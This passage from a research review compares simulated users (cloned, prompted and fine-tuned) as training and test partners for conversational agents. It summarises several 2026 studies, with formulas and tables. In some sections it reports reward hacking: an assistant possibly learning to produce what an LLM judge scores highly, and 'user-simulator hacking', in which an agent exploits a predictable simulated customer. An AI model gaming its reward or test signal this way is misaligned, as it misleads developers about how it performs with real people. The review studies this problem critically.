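The assistant trained with the basic role-player did almost as well as the clone-trained one when both talked to that role-player, but fell nearly ten points behind with either clone. Suh and colleagues suggest that it had optimized for behavior specific to its simulator, but behavior that the simulator lacked fits the scores better. The role-player asks clear, cooperative questions, so the assistant got no practice with users who withhold information or phrase things badly. If it had been benefiting from the role-player's false responses, one would expect it to be clearly ahead with that role-player, and it wasn't. The clone-trained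 assistant's lead over the one trained with the seeded role-player grew as conversations with the clone got longer.

The table also shows that these scores can mislead. Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with the held-out clone by about 12 points, yet people noticed no improvement. The participants had different tasks, which may explain some of this. But the scores came from the same kind of judge that had given the reward in training, so the assistant may also have learned to produce what such judges score highly. Changing the simulated user doesn't reveal this problem, because the judge stays the same. On WildBench, where the judges were different models, the gain from the basic role-player was much smaller than the gain from the clone.

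### Assistants that exploit a predictable user

The reward can also come from a program that checks the result, so the agent can't earn it by impressing a judge. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents handle requests such as booking business travel by editing a database, and a program compares the database with the correct final version. A prompted language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the customer.

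Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with this customer at a *temperature* of 0.1 and another at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the model picks the more likely one about 98 percent of the time, so the customer says nearly the same thing whenever the same situation recurs.

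The agent trained with the predictable, low-temperature customer earned a higher reward in training and improved faster. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with another language model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. In the retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with DeepSeek as the customer. The agent trained with the high-temperature customer stayed stable or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and finished with the higher score.

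The agent trained at low temperature had come to depend on its training customer. Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints from the predictable customer. They don't identify any such phrasings, so the cause of the drop in score is less certain than the drop itself. The agent may instead have had too little practice understanding varied answers. The experiment involved neither clones nor real customers, but it is a clear warning against choosing a simulated user based on how quickly training rewards rise.

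*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific fault in prompted users. The simulated users have access to the right answer so that they can react sensibly to the assistant's attempts, but the prompted ones tended to accept wrong answers or give the right one away too early. In a document-editing task, training with a prompted user lowered the assistant's score for matching the target text from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with a fine-tuned user raised it to 34.6. In mathematics, both improved accuracy, from 82.3 percent to 89.3 percent with the prompted user and 91.5 percent with the fine-tuned one.

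Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as behavioral cloning that grounds the simulator in human behavior, but they fitted it to conversations in which a larger language model played the user. Their experiment shows that imitating a better simulator can help, but it doesn't test simulators cloned from people. They also prove that the harm from an inaccurate simulated user can grow with the square of the conversation's length, as in the bound for a cloned teammate.

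### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between simulated and real users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The participants followed written instructions for 165 airline and retail tasks and talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

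For each kind of behavior, the researchers compared how often it occurred among simulated customers ($M$) and among people ($H$):

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

The table applies this formula to four behaviors of GPT-4o, as percentages of messages.

| Behavior | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
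| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

An overall index combines such similarities with how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match those with people, and how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Even a perfect score for behavior would not show that the simulated customers are realistic as individuals, because the formula compares averages. For example, a model whose customers are all slightly impatient could match the average of a population in which a few people are furious.

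Simulated customers also made the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent when general-purpose models played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most of these models than with people. The models tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite when the agent made a mistake.

Four of the 31 models had been fine-tuned to simulate users or write more like people, and they did worse than most of the prompted ones. UserLM-8B, which is fitted to WildChat users much like Suh and colleagues' clone, scored only 62.0. It sometimes dropped its role and introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

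This result doesn't contradict Suh and colleagues, because the two studies tested clones on different tasks. In open conversation, a clone needs only a short intent and can respond much as the recorded users did. In τ-bench, it has to stick to a detailed story about a flight or an order, which WildChat users never had to do. Suh and colleagues expect their own clone to struggle there for this reason. Zhou and colleagues also measured resemblance, not how well an assistant trained with each model would do with people, so their results don't show that role-players are better training partners. They do show that a clone can lose its advantage when a developer moves it to a new task.

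Better prompting is not an easy fix. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's prompt using what they had learned about people. Some behaviors became more realistic, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants' ratings also raise a problem for automatic rewards, because they often disagreed with τ-bench's database check. Of the conversations the check marked as failures, participants judged 70.6 percent successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known faults in the benchmark may explain some of this disagreement. Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem either, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did and was more likely to say it would use the agent again.

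### Adding reasons and difficult behavior

*MIMESIS*, published in October 2026, adds two training stages to cloning. The researchers first fine-tuned models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on 21.2 million examples of people's next messages. They then trained the simulator on 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. This taught it to write out a similar thought, hidden from the assistant, before each message. Finally, they trained it by reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. One task rewards it for acting out 13 kinds of difficult behavior in customer service, including judging answers by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements late and not answering the assistant's questions.

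The reward for acting out a behavior is

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5},$$

where $e$ scores whether the behavior appears, $p$ its timing, $n$ how natural it is and $c$ whether it fits the facts of the task. The program halves the reward if the simulator describes the behavior instead of showing it. Two-thirds of the examples in this task call for a difficult behavior, while a language model found at most 862 instances in the 2,155 real conversations. The result is therefore no longer a plain clone, and in this task it practices being difficult more often than people are. That could still make it a good training partner, just as cloned drivers that swerved too much produced capable agents.

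To test this, the researchers trained one agent with the 9-billion-parameter simulator and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 points compared with 26.1. Some of the test users were fine-tuned simulators, and at least one came from the same project as much of the new simulator's training data, so shared errors might have inflated the agent's lead. But the lead was about 3.4 points both with the fine-tuned simulators and with the five general-purpose models.

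The hidden thoughts can also help train the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads what the simulated user thought of each reply and writes a note on how to improve it. Training then gives more weight to the words in the reply that the agent would have been more likely to produce if it had seen the note. This method raised the average to 31.1. It also gives the simulator more influence over the agent, because its errors about what users think now affect the coaching as well as the conversation.

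No people talked to either agent in these comparisons, so the gain has been shown only with simulated users. The main evidence that the simulator makes tasks about as hard as people do is also incomplete. *MIMESIS* reports a success rate of 63.6 percent with real users for an agent based on GPT-5.5, and the fine-tuned simulators come within 10.3 points of it. Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same rate for an agent based on GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same 451 people, the comparison mixes two agents, and the newer agent's success rate with real users is unknown.
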